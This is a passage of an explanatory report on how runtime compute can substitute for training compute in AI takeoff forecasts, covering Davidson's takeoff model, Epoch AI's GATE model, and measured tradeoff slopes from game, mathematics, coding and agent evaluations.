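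So to a first approximation, the same takeoff begins earlier. How much earlier depends on how fast training runs were growing before investors woke up to AI. *Bio Anchors* projects growth of about 0.36 OOMs a year, according to the *Takeoff speeds report*. At that pace, growing by 1.7 OOMs takes a little under five years, which is close to the shift in Davidson's best-guess date. At the 0.7 OOMs a year he expects after wake-up, it would take less than two and a half years.

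This rough calculation treats the economy as a single block, but the tradeoff affects research differently. There are far fewer researchers to replace, so the surplus is larger and developers can use more of it for thinking. *Takeoff speeds report* says that with the tradeoff, AI can fully automate software research "much earlier". The model starts with 1.6 million people in software research in 2022 and adds about 20% a year, which makes roughly 60 million by 2040. It also treats AIs as ten times more productive in research than in ordinary work, relative to people, because they can run so much faster. After wake-up, about a tenth of the world's compute runs AIs on software research, according to the same report, which is half the cap in Davidson's summary. With that share and $m$ equal to 1, AI could take over software research with a training run about 2.9 OOMs smaller than 10³⁶ FLOP.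 That is more than an OOM before it could replace everyone else. Since automated research speeds up everything that follows, takeoff could become shorter through this route even though the gap barely changes. (The calculation leaves out compute for experiments.)

Davidson says that his count of software researchers is 10 to 100 times too high because he estimated it from the sector's share of world output. He considers this harmless because training compute is nearly always the bottleneck. But when the model allows the tradeoff, the number of people to replace helps determine how small the training run can be. Correcting the count would add another 0.5 to 1 OOM to the saving in training compute, enough to exceed Schneider-Joseph's limit of 3 OOM.

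Longer thinking, however, reduces the productivity advantage. That advantage rests on a guess that AIs might think 1,000 times as fast as people. Davidson converts this into a tenfold gain because one fast researcher wastes less effort than many slow ones working in parallel. An AI that spends hundreds of times as long thinking about each problem loses most of that speed advantage. Allowing for this reduces the saving in software research from about 2.9 OOMs to 2.5. Parallel attempts would preserve the speed, but they suit fewer problems.

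The tradeoff also changes how many digital workers there are at full automation. Without it, the first AGI arrives along with the capacity to run trillions of copies. The tradeoff lets developers bring full automation forward until the surplus runs out or they hit the cap. If the surplus runs out first, runtime compute determines the date, and there are just enough digital workers to replace the human ones. Their number then grows very fast. If $m$ is 1, each further OOM of effective compute gives two more OOMs of workers until the largest run reaches 10³⁶ FLOP.

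### Where the spare compute comes from

The tradeoff depends on a surplus of runtime compute, which shrinks if AGI takes less than 10³⁶ FLOP to train. If training took 10³⁴ FLOP and each AGI still needed 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to run, the training chips could run 100 billion copies. That is only 1.5 OOMs more than the number of workers to replace, and with $m$ equal to 1, using this surplus for longer thinking would reduce the training requirement by less than one OOM. At 10³¹ FLOP, the chips could run too few copies to replace everyone even without longer thinking, so the tradeoff could not bring full automation forward, although it might still help in research.

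The tradeoff therefore shortens long timelines much more than short ones. Someone who expects AGI from a training run not much larger than today's has little reason to change their forecast for full automation because of the tradeoff.

The same pattern holds in a scenario that Schneider-Joseph himself found plausible. He wrote in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* that he would not be surprised if artificial networks could match the brain with 1% as many synapses, partly because their faster serial processing lets them make more use of the tradeoff. A model 100 times smaller would need roughly 10,000 times less training compute and 100 times less runtime compute. The training chips could again run 100 billion copies, so any further trading would save less than one OOM. The option he wanted Davidson to switch on would therefore make little difference to full automation in that scenario.

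He also asked for a sensitivity analysis that varies pairs of inputs, because varying one input while keeping the others at their defaults can be misleading. For example, the tradeoff looks like one of the more important assumptions about the date of AGI when the training requirement is 10³⁶ FLOP, but it hardly matters at 10³¹ FLOP.

The reason AGI would need so much training may also limit how useful the surplus is. A model can need 10³⁶ FLOP to train and only 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to run if its training involves long horizons, so that feedback comes slowly. Davidson gives long horizons as a reason for this combination, and he says in *Takeoff speeds report* that very high training requirements make him think AGI needs them. But longer thinking is most useful when someone can check the results quickly. If it takes a year to find out whether a business plan is good, a developer can generate a hundred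 plans in an afternoon and still have no reliable way to pick the best one. Spare runtime compute may therefore be most plentiful when it helps least with the remaining tasks, and a fixed slope would then overstate how much training it can replace.

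## How much runtime compute can replace training compute

Davidson's rule for exchanging training compute for thinking time needs a slope and a cap. Researchers have measured both for some kinds of task, first a board game in 2021 and later mathematics, code and hacking, but nobody has measured either for most paid work. Most of the measured slopes are between about 0.5 and 2, and longer thinking has usually replaced one or two OOMs of training compute.

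### Lines of equal performance

Each AI system can be plotted as a point on a chart with training compute on the horizontal axis and runtime compute per task on the vertical axis, both on logarithmic scales. A line joins the systems that do equally well on some test, and the tradeoff slope $m$ is the steepness of that line.

Epoch AI uses the same definition in its argument about increasing returns. With $f$ for output, $T$ for training compute and $I$ for runtime compute, it assumes that

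$$f(T, I) = f\left(\frac{T}{x},\; I \times x^{m}\right)$$

for any factor $x$. Epoch AI puts $m$ at around 1, "though with substantial uncertainty", and expects the exchange to work over only a few OOMs.

Drawing the line directly requires a family of models with different amounts of training, which is expensive. A forecaster can also estimate $m$ from two separate curves. If a score rises by $a$ points for each OOM of training and by $b$ points for each OOM of runtime, then replacing one OOM of training takes $m = a/b$ OOMs of runtime. On a test where longer thinking barely helps, $b$ is small and $m$ is large, and if longer thinking doesn't help at all, no amount of runtime compute can replace training.

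### The board game Hex

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured the trade-off between training compute and runtime compute in Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. The agents used AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a tree search that looks ahead at possible moves. Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes, saved 2,800 snapshots during training, and rated the snapshots by playing them against each other and against a program that plays perfectly on small boards.

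Jones then varied the search on the 9 × 9 board from 1 to 512 positions per move, compared with 64 during training. Each tenfold increase in training compute let an agent play equally well with about 15 times less runtime compute, until the search was down to a single position. That gives $m = \log_{10} 15 \approx 1.2$.

Villalobos and Atkinson repeated and extended this experiment in 2023, and found that the slope changes with the level of play. Among weak players, replacing one OOM of training took about 1.6 OOMs of runtime. Among strong players, 1.1 OOMs of runtime replaced 1.6 OOMs of training, so $m$ fell to 0.7. Near perfect play, the tradeoff disappeared, because a larger network could not reach that level without more search.

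Hex is unusually well suited to search. The rules are built into the program, so it can compute exactly what position each move leads to, and every game ends with a clear winner.

### What each technique could do in 2023

Villalobos and Atkinson also studied techniques from outside games. For each one they estimated the *span*, the range over which the exchange rate between the two kinds of compute is better than 6 to 1. The last column of the table is runtime divided by training, except for tree search, where it gives the two slopes from Hex.

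| Technique | Span in training compute | Span in runtime compute | Implied m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller model, more training data | 1.2 OOMs | 0.7 OOMs | 0.6 |
| Pruning (deleting weights after training) | about 1 OOM | about 1 OOM | about 1 |
| Tree search in Hex | 1.6 OOMs | 1.6 OOMs | 0.7 to 1.6 |
| Many attempts, only a few submitted | 1 OOM | 1.45 OOMs | 1.5 |
| Many attempts, all checked automatically | 3 OOMs | 6 OOMs | 2 |

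Smaller models and pruning only help a developer who wants to save runtime compute. Pruning, for instance, requires retraining the network after each round of deletions. If each round deletes a fifth of the remaining weights, cutting the network to a tenth of its size takes about 4.5 times as much training compute in total. Davidson's model requires a way to make up for a training run that is too small, and neither technique provides one.

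The figures for repeated attempts come from AlphaCode, a system that writes programs for coding competitions. When it could submit only ten programs per problem, generating more candidates eventually stopped helping, because the filter that chose which to submit did not always pick correct ones. With unlimited submissions, the gains continued. But Villalobos and Atkinson had little confidence in the span of six OOMs, which they got by extrapolating to twice the range of their data. On an easier mathematics test, the gains leveled off.

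They could not fit a curve for chain of thought, since systems at the time either used it or didn't.

Some techniques can also be combined. In Hex, changing both the network's size and the search gave a span nearly equal to the sum of their separate spans. Villalobos and Atkinson thought this was a special case, since techniques that work in similar ways interfere with each other, and they expected combinations to save around 2 or 3 OOMs. Compared with GPT-4, they expected 1 to 2 extra OOMs of runtime compute to replace about 1 OOM of training compute on most language tasks that don't depend on specific facts. For tasks that need step-by-step reasoning, they expected 2 to 3 extra OOMs to replace about 2. They expected more only where solutions are easy to check, with 5 to 6 extra OOMs replacing 3 or 4. They doubted that many economically important tasks were of this kind, but mentioned hacking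 and chip design as possible exceptions.

### Harder questions need more than extra time

The benefit of extra runtime compute depends on how hard the question is for the language model. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 competition mathematics problems. They sorted the problems into five groups by how often the model got them right over 2,048 attempts. They let the model revise its answers repeatedly or search for a solution while a second model judged each step. They compared it with a model about 14 times as large that answered once.

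The comparison gave both models the same total compute, for training and running together. The smaller model could put what it saved on training into thinking, but the more questions it had to answer, the less it could use on each. If $R$ is the number of tokens generated in use divided by the number of tokens in the training data, the smaller model's allowance was

$$14 + \frac{3 \times 13}{R}$$

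times the compute for one of its ordinary answers. Snell and colleagues tried $R$ at 0.16, 0.79 and 22, which gives allowances of about 258, 63 and 16. A single answer from the larger model already costs 14 times as much as one from the smaller model, so compared with the larger model these are multiples of 18, 4.5 and 1.1.

The training gap is 1.15 OOMs, so if the smaller model needs 18 times the larger model's runtime compute to match it, $m$ is 1.1. If it needs only 1.1 times as much, $m$ is close to zero. On easy questions, the smaller model with extra thinking outperformed the larger model even as $R$ rose, so $m$ is very low there. On questions of medium difficulty, it generally did better at the smaller values of $R$, which suggests an $m$ of about 1 or less. On the hardest questions, extra thinking helped very little, and the larger model was the better choice.

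The runtime compute needed also depends on the method. Snell and colleagues needed up to four times less compute when they matched the method to each question's difficulty than when the model made many separate attempts and a judge picked one. Over a training gap of this size, a factor of four changes $m$ by about 0.5. Their figure leaves out the compute used to estimate each question's difficulty, so the saving would be smaller in practice.

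A made-up example shows why difficulty has such a large effect. Suppose a program can check the answers, and ten times as much training compute produces a model that uses about three times as much runtime compute per attempt. If the extra training raises the chance of solving a problem from 1% to 10%, the weaker model can match it with about ten attempts, which together use about three times as much compute as one attempt by the better model, so $m$ is 0.5. If the extra training raises the chance from 0.001% to 1%, the weaker model needs about 1,000 attempts, and $m$ is 2.5. If the weaker model has no chance of solving the problem, extra attempts don't help.

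Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, found a similar range in real models. They let models try each problem up to 10,000 times and measured *coverage*, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt. On mathematics problems, the coverage of Pythia-160M, a tiny language model, rose from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. But on competitive programming, all eight Pythia models scored zero even with 10,000 attempts, perhaps because they had seen too little code in training.

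Brown and colleagues also compared two models from Meta's Llama 3 family, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. With equal runtime compute, the smaller model had higher coverage on three sets of mathematics problems, even though it took only about a ninth of the training compute if both models were trained on the same amount of text. On competitive programming, the larger model was almost always the better use of compute.

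Within one model family and task, the coverage curves had similar shapes and differed mainly by a sideways shift on a logarithmic scale. A weaker model therefore needs roughly a fixed multiple of the stronger model's attempts to reach any given level of coverage. This supports using a constant slope for a single kind of task, but not for the whole economy.

### Knowing which answer is right

Coverage overstates what a user gets, because someone still has to find the correct attempt. Automatic tests can do this in programming. In a study by Brown and colleagues, one model solved 15.9% of real software issues with one attempt at each and 56% with 250 attempts, and each project's own tests identified the working solutions.

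On mathematics problems without such a check, extra attempts barely improved the final answers. Increasing runtime compute a hundredfold, from 100 attempts to 10,000, raised the smaller Llama model's coverage from 82.9% to 98.4%. Brown and colleagues then chose final answers in two common ways, by taking the most frequent one or by letting another model score them. The better result rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

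A model that makes its attempts in sequence can sometimes notice mistakes in earlier ones, which it cannot do when each attempt is separate. Snell and colleagues found that easy questions benefited most from repeated revision, while hard ones did best with a mixture of revision and fresh attempts. About 38% of the time, their model revised a correct answer into a wrong one, so they added a step that picked the best answer from the whole sequence.

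Working in sequence also takes longer than making attempts in parallel. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 500 mathematics problems with s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model. Longer reasoning needed fewer tokens than a majority vote over many attempts, but the vote could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times as fast. The tradeoff slope measures only compute, so it leaves out this difference in speed.

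### Reasoning models with more time

Since 2024 the evidence has come mostly from curves that show how one model's score changes with its runtime compute. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a 2025 paper by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, collects several of them. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, OpenAI's o1 went from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much runtime compute, or about 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 improved at nearly the same rate on another version of AIME, as did several OpenAI models on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Ord notes that scores for other combinations of model and test rise more slowly or level off below 80%.

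Curves for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, extend to much larger budgets. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran frontier models on cybersecurity, software, mathematics, academic and healthcare tasks. Its *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million tokens to 10 million improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. Agents solved about 8% of the short hacking challenges only when given at least 10 million tokens. But on HealthBench, a medical test, every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI argues that agents gain most when they can check their own work, for instance by running code or trying out an attack.

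In simulated attacks on a company network and an industrial control system, AISI found gains of up to 59% when it raised the token budget from 10 million to 100 million, with no sign of a plateau. The success rate on its cyber tasks rises by about the same amount each time AISI doubles the budget, so steady progress takes exponentially more compute. AISI cautions that its samples are too small to estimate the success rates precisely.

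A flat curve is harder to interpret than a rising one. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a curve can be flat because the model has reached its limit or because the test doesn't let the model use the extra compute well.

These curves give $b$ but not $a$, because AI companies rarely disclose how much compute they used to train their latest models. AISI's results still allow a rough estimate of $m$. AISI measures the length of hacking tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. For one recent model, that length rose from around 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to around 4 hours with 50 million. AISI had estimated that, with the budget fixed at 2.5 million tokens, new models double the length every 4.7 months, so a sixfold increase takes about a year. For this model, using 20 times as many tokens (1.3 OOMs) therefore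 had about the same effect as a year of progress in training. That makes $m$ 1.3 if effective training compute grows by one OOM a year, 2.6 if it grows by half an OOM, and 0.65 if it grows by two.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, gives another rough check. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score that December. With growth of one OOM a year, $m$ would be 1.4. But GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold. If prices follow compute, $m$ falls to 0.7.

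Both estimates depend on an assumed rate of growth, and neither counts FLOP directly. They are at least consistent with the older measurements.

### Longer thinking and better training

Giving a fixed model more time is different from training a model to make better use of its time. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), Ord tried to separate the two by comparing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with an earlier Claude model that he assumed was its starting point. Sonnet 3.7 had been trained with reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning, and could make use of reasoning up to 30 times as long.

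The new model scored 34 percentage points higher than the old one on a set of difficult mathematics problems. Ord estimated that it would have gained 6 points with the same number of tokens as the old model, and that longer reasoning added the other 28, or 82% of the gain. The share from longer reasoning was 63% on graduate-level science questions and 92% on a mock version of AIME. Two researchers at Epoch AI had earlier estimated this share at about half, by comparing the old model with Sonnet 3.7 with its thinking mode off. But even with thinking off, Sonnet 3.7 wrote answers about twice as long as the old model's, so some of the gain they attributed to training probably came from extra runtime.

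Reasoning of that length became useful only with the new training, so the old model could not have gained 28 points by thinking for longer. Epoch AI makes the related point in its reply to Ord that reinforcement learning can make tasks possible that a model could not do before with any amount of runtime compute. In Davidson's rule, this kind of training raises the cap on the tradeoff. A forecaster who applies today's long curves to models from before 2024 will overestimate what those models could have done.

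Ord also estimated, from the slopes of OpenAI's charts, that ten times as much reinforcement learning improves scores by about as much as three times as much runtime compute used for longer reasoning. This implies an $m$ of 0.5 if "training compute" means only the reinforcement learning stage, but $m$ is higher if it means total training compute. In an example of Ord's, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the compute of the earlier stage, which gives an $m$ of about 13. Once the two stages use equal compute, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5, and $m$ is about 0.65.

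Those slopes come from few data points, on charts that mostly lack numbers on the compute axis. Epoch AI adds that better algorithms can greatly improve the returns to reinforcement learning. In one smaller-scale study, a newer method had more than twice the slope of a common alternative.

For the earlier stage of training, Ord writes that two studies, one by Jones and one by Villalobos and Atkinson, found that replacing 100 times as much training compute takes about 1,000 times as much runtime compute. That figure overstates Jones's result, which implies about 225 times, and is at the top of the 100 to 1,000 range that Villalobos and Atkinson gave for reasoning tasks.

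In AISI's tests, newer models did much better without a larger token budget. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in the attack on the company network, while Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, completed 9.8. AISI also has a set of shorter tasks, and it reports that two newer models succeeded nearly every time on even the longest of these with only 2.5 million tokens. Newer models also tend to gain more from a larger budget, so a slope measured on one generation may not fit the next.

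### Longer tasks also use more tokens

An AI may use many tokens because the task is large. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that the useful measure is an AI's running cost as a fraction of what a person would cost for the same task. If a task twice as long takes twice as many tokens, the fraction stays the same. Davidson's runtime requirement also stays the same for longer tasks, because it is a rate per second of work.

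When AISI raised the budget of the best models it tested from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, the hacking tasks they could do lengthened from roughly 2 hours of human work to 14. The budget grew 20-fold and the tasks grew sevenfold, so the budget per hour of human work grew only about threefold. A forecaster who treated the full 20-fold increase as an inference multiplier would greatly underestimate the number of digital workers.

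AISI also looked at the fewest tokens any agent needed for each of 289 software and hacking tasks. It describes this number as rising roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, but its round figures rise faster, from thousands of tokens for a one-minute task to millions for an hour and billions for a week. On those figures, the runtime requirement would be higher for longer jobs.

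Redwood Research expects each model to have a range in which its costs rise in line with human costs, followed by diminishing returns. For tasks that are easy to check, it guesses that doubling the task length beyond this range takes about eight times as much compute. In AISI's tests, a 20-fold increase in compute extended task length by much more than that rate implies, which suggests that the models were still partly within the range where costs rise in line with human costs.

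### Which numbers a forecaster can use

The bounds from 2023 have held up fairly well for mathematics and similar reasoning tasks. The published curves for o1 and Sonnet 3.7 cover between 1.5 and 2 OOMs of runtime compute, close to what Villalobos and Atkinson expected. Useful runtime budgets are now much larger in software and hacking. AISI reports that one recent model made progress with up to a billion tokens on Epoch AI's MirrorCode, where models rebuild existing programs from scratch. But much of that reflects the size of the task, and nobody has shown that giving a fixed model more runtime compute can make up for more than three OOMs of missing training compute. The only higher estimate is the extrapolation from AlphaCode.

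However, Villalobos and Atkinson measured from models like GPT-4 that answered almost immediately, and they expected companies to keep widely used models cheap to run. Companies now sell models that reason at length by default, so part of the span is already in use. Adding two OOMs to a forecast that starts from today's reasoning models would count some of the runtime compute twice.

With those limits in mind, these are reasonable values to put into a model like Davidson's:

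| Kind of task | Slope m | Most training it could replace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code, formal proofs and hacking, with automatic checks | 1 to 2 | 2 to 3 OOMs |
| Mathematics and other reasoning that the model can sometimes do | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1 to 2 OOMs |
| Problems that the model almost never solves, with no reliable check | no usable value | close to zero |
| Work where feedback is slow or unclear | not measured | 1 OOM at most, as a guess |

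The last row covers a large part of the economy, including management, sales, teaching, most legal work and research projects that take months to show results. HealthBench comes closest to providing evidence on such work, and the models that AISI tested on it stopped improving early.

This matters most for full automation, because in Davidson's model a shortage of work on a few tasks holds back everything else. With $m$ equal to 1, there was enough spare runtime compute to make the final training run about 1.8 OOMs smaller. At the growth rate of 0.36 OOMs a year that *Bio Anchors* projected, that would bring full automation forward by about five years. If the tasks that are hardest to check allow a reduction of only one OOM, full automation comes less than three years sooner. Software research could still be automated earlier by a larger margin, because tests can catch many mistakes.

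## Models that choose how to divide compute

Davidson's model divides the world's compute by fixed rules, regardless of how much a chip would be worth in another use. But if training compute and runtime compute can substitute for each other, some divisions get the same work done with fewer chips. Epoch AI has worked out which division needs the fewest chips for a fixed amount of work. Its later model, *GATE*, chooses the division again in every simulated year, along with how many chips to build.

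### The cheapest way to do a fixed amount of work

Suppose a developer knows how much work a model will do over its lifetime and how good the work has to be. The developer can train the model heavily and run it cheaply, or train it less and use more runtime compute on each answer. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* shows that the total is lowest when

$$\text{training share} = \frac{m}{1+m}, \qquad \text{runtime share} = \frac{1}{1+m}$$

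where $m$ is the tradeoff slope. To see why, write $T$ for training compute and $I$ for all the runtime compute the model will ever use. Increasing training by 1% costs 1% of $T$ and saves about $m$% of $I$. It pays to train more as long as the saving is larger than the cost, and to train less when it is smaller. The total is therefore lowest when $T = mI$.

In Epoch AI's example, a developer has 300 zettaFLOP (one zettaFLOP is 10²¹ operations) and splits it equally between training and runtime, with $m$ equal to 2. Raising training compute by about 0.1 OOMs, from 150 to 189 zettaFLOP, lets the developer cut runtime compute by about 0.2 OOMs, from 150 to 94, so the same work takes 283 zettaFLOP in total. Training compute is then twice runtime compute, as the rule requires, and no further reduction is possible. If the developer instead uses all 300 zettaFLOP, putting 200 into training and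 100 into runtime gets about 19% more work done than the equal split.

A split between training and runtime compute that is slightly off the best one requires only a little more total compute. If $m$ is 1, the best split is equal. A three-to-one split in either direction raises the total by 15%, and a ten-to-one split raises it by 74%.

The rule predicts that training and runtime will take similar amounts of compute. For slopes $m$ between 0.5 and 2, a range that covers most of the measurements, the runtime share lies between two thirds and one third. One use would be more than ten times as large as the other only if $m$ were above 10 or below 0.1. Epoch AI set out to explain why a year of answering users at OpenAI seemed to take about as much compute as training a model.

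The slope only has to hold near the division that developers choose, so the rule doesn't require trading training compute for runtime compute over many OOMs. It fails once a developer has used up the known ways of saving runtime compute. If demand keeps growing after that, runtime can take most of the chips and extra training won't help. Epoch AI also leaves out three factors it considers less important: memory limits on running models, the falling price of compute, and uncertainty about demand. Uncertain demand could be expensive, though, because the developer has to train the model before knowing how many people will use it. With $m$ equal to 1, a developer who prepares for ten times the demand that arrives ends up with the ten-to-one split and spends 74% more than necessary.

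### Train once, deploy many

When a developer expects more work, the rule says to increase training and runtime in the same proportion. The work done then grows faster than the compute, which is the "train once, deploy many" argument. Epoch AI derives it from two assumptions. With a given model, twice as much runtime compute produces twice as much output, and the tradeoff slope is constant. Together they imply

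$$\text{output} \propto I \times T^{m}$$

Epoch AI illustrates this with a developer who uses 10²⁶ FLOP on training and the same amount on runtime, with $m$ equal to 1. Doubling either one doubles output and raises total compute by half, while doubling both quadruples output and doubles total compute. In general, doubling both multiplies output by $2^{1+m}$, which is about 2.8 if $m$ is 0.5 and 8 if $m$ is 2.

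The formula produces explosive growth if nothing limits it. In a toy economy that Epoch AI describes, half of all chips go to training AIs, and the other half run the AIs, which make more chips. Each doubling of the chip stock also doubles accumulated training, which makes the AIs twice as productive. With Epoch AI's starting values, the stock initially grows at 50% per unit of time, but the equations give an infinite number of chips after about 3.1 units.

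Epoch AI claims increasing returns only for some number of doublings of the chip stock, because every product needs some minimum amount of compute. A model cannot write an original token with less than about one operation, for instance, so at some point more training stops reducing the compute needed per token.

The number of doublings depends on whether better training keeps reducing the runtime compute that tasks need. The evidence for this is rather weak on tasks that current models already do well. The usual method is to train a smaller model on more data, which Villalobos and Atkinson found saves at most 0.7 orders of magnitude of runtime compute. Better training can save far more on tasks that a model rarely gets right, because it replaces hundreds or thousands of failed attempts. The returns are therefore likely to be large for the hardest work that AI can do and small for routine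 work.

The argument also assumes that one training run serves everyone. If four developers split the same compute equally and each trains its own model, the formula gives a quarter of a single developer's output when $m = 1$ and a sixteenth when $m = 2$.

### Which tasks come within range

*GATE* includes the tradeoff in a simulation of the world economy. An imaginary decision-maker, called a social planner, controls all output and compute and tries to maximise people's consumption over time. Each year the planner divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research. The planner also divides effective compute between training and running AI.

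*GATE* treats all training as a single run that never ends. This assumption matters less while compute is growing quickly. If training compute triples every year, the latest year supplies two thirds of the accumulated total, so the total is close to what a fresh run could use. If growth slowed, the assumption would matter more, because compute from earlier years would still count in full.

The planner can extend what a trained model can do by letting it think for longer. Write $C_T$ for the training compute so far and $\iota_{\max}$ for the largest inference multiplier that still helps. The model's reach is then

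$$\text{reach} = C_T \times \iota_{\max}^{1/m}$$

With a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP, a maximum multiplier of 100 and $m$ equal to 2, the reach is 10³¹ FLOP, so AI can perform any task that would otherwise need a training run of up to that size. The planner uses the extra runtime compute only on tasks that need it, so a high maximum doesn't increase the compute used on easy tasks.

*GATE* then converts reach into a share of tasks. The share stays at its starting level of 10% until reach passes a threshold. Above the threshold it rises by the same number of percentage points for each OOM, until it gets to 100%. The main default settings are these:

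| Setting | Default | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tradeoff slope (m) | 2 | 1 to 4 |
| Maximum inference multiplier | 100,000 | 1,000 to 10 million |
| Largest training run at the start of 2025 | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ |
| Training compute needed for all tasks | $10^{36.5}$ FLOP | 10³³ to 10⁴¹ |
| Part of the distance from that first run to full automation over which automation rises | 55% | 40% to 80% |
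| Compute to run one digital worker for a year, easiest tasks | 10¹⁵ FLOP | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Increase in that compute from the easiest to the hardest tasks | 9 OOMs | 7 to 11 OOMs |

Between the first training run and the requirement for all tasks there are 10.8 OOMs, and 55% of that is 5.9. Automation therefore starts to rise when reach passes about $10^{30.6}$ FLOP. The default multiplier adds 2.5 OOMs to the reach of any training run, so a run of about 10²⁸ FLOP is enough to start automation and a run of 10³⁴ is enough to bring every task within range. (*GATE* measures effective compute against the algorithms of 2025 and Davidson against those of 2020, so their figures are not directly comparable.)

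Between the two thresholds, each order of magnitude of reach lets AI perform about another 15% of all tasks. With a training run of 10³² FLOP, AI can perform 32% of tasks without extra thinking. Longer thinking raises this to 70%, so more than half of the tasks AI can do in the middle of the transition depend on longer thinking.

### What each digital worker costs to run

The number of digital workers on task $i$ is

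$$N_i = \frac{C_{I,i}}{R_i}, \qquad R_i = \max\left(1, \frac{\text{training needed}}{\text{training done}}\right)^{m} \times 10^{\gamma_0+\gamma_1 i}$$

where $C_{I,i}$ is the runtime compute that the planner gives to the task and $R_i$ is its runtime requirement. The first factor is the inference multiplier for that task, and works in the same way as the penalty in Davidson's version of the tradeoff. The second is the minimum cost of a worker who needs no extra thinking. Tasks run from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest, and this minimum rises steadily between them.

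If a task needs 10³¹ FLOP of training, the earlier run of 10³⁰ FLOP falls short by a factor of 10. With $m$ equal to 2, each worker then needs 100 times the minimum runtime compute. The task is only just feasible, and the same chips can run only a hundredth as many workers as they could after a tenfold larger training run.

The minimum also rises steeply from the easiest tasks to the hardest. For the easiest, *GATE* uses the compute that early neural networks needed to read about 20 printed characters a second. For the hardest, it starts from an estimate of the human brain's compute and raises it to 10²⁴ FLOP a year. An H100 chip performs about 3 × 10²² FLOP in a year, so one worker on the hardest tasks would need more than 30 of them until algorithms improve. *GATE* interpolates the figures for other tasks between character recognition and the brain, rather than estimating them from real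 jobs. Davidson assumed a much smaller difference, with the easiest fifth of tasks needing about a hundredth of the compute that AGI needs.

The next table uses the default settings, with a training run of 10³² FLOP and the same 10³⁰ FLOP of runtime compute a year for each task.

| Position of the task | Training needed | Inference multiplier | Digital workers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% of the way up | $10^{31.9}$ FLOP | 1 | 2 trillion |
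| 40% | $10^{32.5}$ FLOP | 12 | 21 billion |
| 50% | $10^{33.2}$ FLOP | 250 | 130 million |
| 60% | $10^{33.9}$ FLOP | 5,200 | 760,000 |
| 80% | $10^{35.2}$ FLOP | not possible | none |

Longer thinking increases the range of tasks that can be automated (the extensive margin), but leaves few workers (the intensive margin) for the tasks it adds, which are the hardest. The number of workers falls by a factor of about 2.6 million between the 30% and 60% positions. Longer thinking accounts for a factor of 5,200, and the higher minimum compute requirement accounts for the remaining factor of 500.

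### How the planner weighs training against runtime

A sensible planner would give more compute to tasks whose workers need more of it, because tasks in *GATE* are complements, as they are in Davidson's model, and a shortage of work on one holds back the rest. The default settings imply that if each worker on one task needs 100 times as much compute as a worker on another, the first task should get about six times as much compute in total. It would then have about a sixteenth as many workers as the second task, compared with a hundredth under an equal split.

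The harder choice is between running AI now and training a better model. All compute used in a year has to fit within

$$\text{training} + \text{runtime on all tasks} \leq \text{total effective compute}$$

Moving compute to training means fewer digital workers this year, but it lets digital workers do new tasks and reduces the runtime compute each one needs on every task that still depends on longer thinking. If the training run grows by 1%, each worker on those tasks needs about $m$% less runtime compute. Workers on easier tasks need just as much as before, because they already use the minimum.

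*GATE* therefore applies the "train once, deploy many" argument only to work beyond the training run. If the planner had just one period, wanted a fixed amount of work and used all its runtime compute on such tasks, the division that needed the least total compute would again be the static one, with $m$ times as much training as runtime. This benefit of training shrinks as more of the runtime compute goes to routine tasks. But in *GATE* training carries over to later years, while runtime compute is gone at the end of the year, so a patient planner will give up some output today for workers who need less runtime compute in every later year.

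In *GATE*, as in Davidson's model, extra copies of an AI add little output until AI can do most tasks, so chips are more useful for training early on. With the default settings and constant capital, going from just enough digital workers to an unlimited number doubles output when AI can do half of all tasks and multiplies it by 10 when AI can do 90%.

According to Epoch AI's documentation, training compute in *GATE* falls to zero once AI can do every task, because training is valuable mainly for letting AI do new tasks. The equations imply that training would stop later if the last tasks still depend on longer thinking, since more training would keep reducing the compute needed to run AI workers on those tasks. This gain ends only when the training run alone meets the requirement of the hardest tasks. Epoch AI expects *GATE* to predict poorly around and after full automation, partly because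 further training may in reality be useful for work that people can't do.

Building more chips eases the trade-off between training and runtime compute, but building them quickly is expensive. Under the default settings, adding 10% to the world's stock within a year costs about a third more than the chips' normal price, and adding 100% costs ten times the normal price. About 30% of the stock also wears out each year. Better software avoids these costs because it makes every existing chip more useful for both purposes, while better hardware helps only once someone installs it.

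### Does the multiplier change the date?

Epoch AI asked Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, to review *GATE*, and he spent about three hours on it. He wrote in Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan* that the paper includes many considerations without showing how much they matter. He asked about inference compute, "does including it in the model make any difference?"

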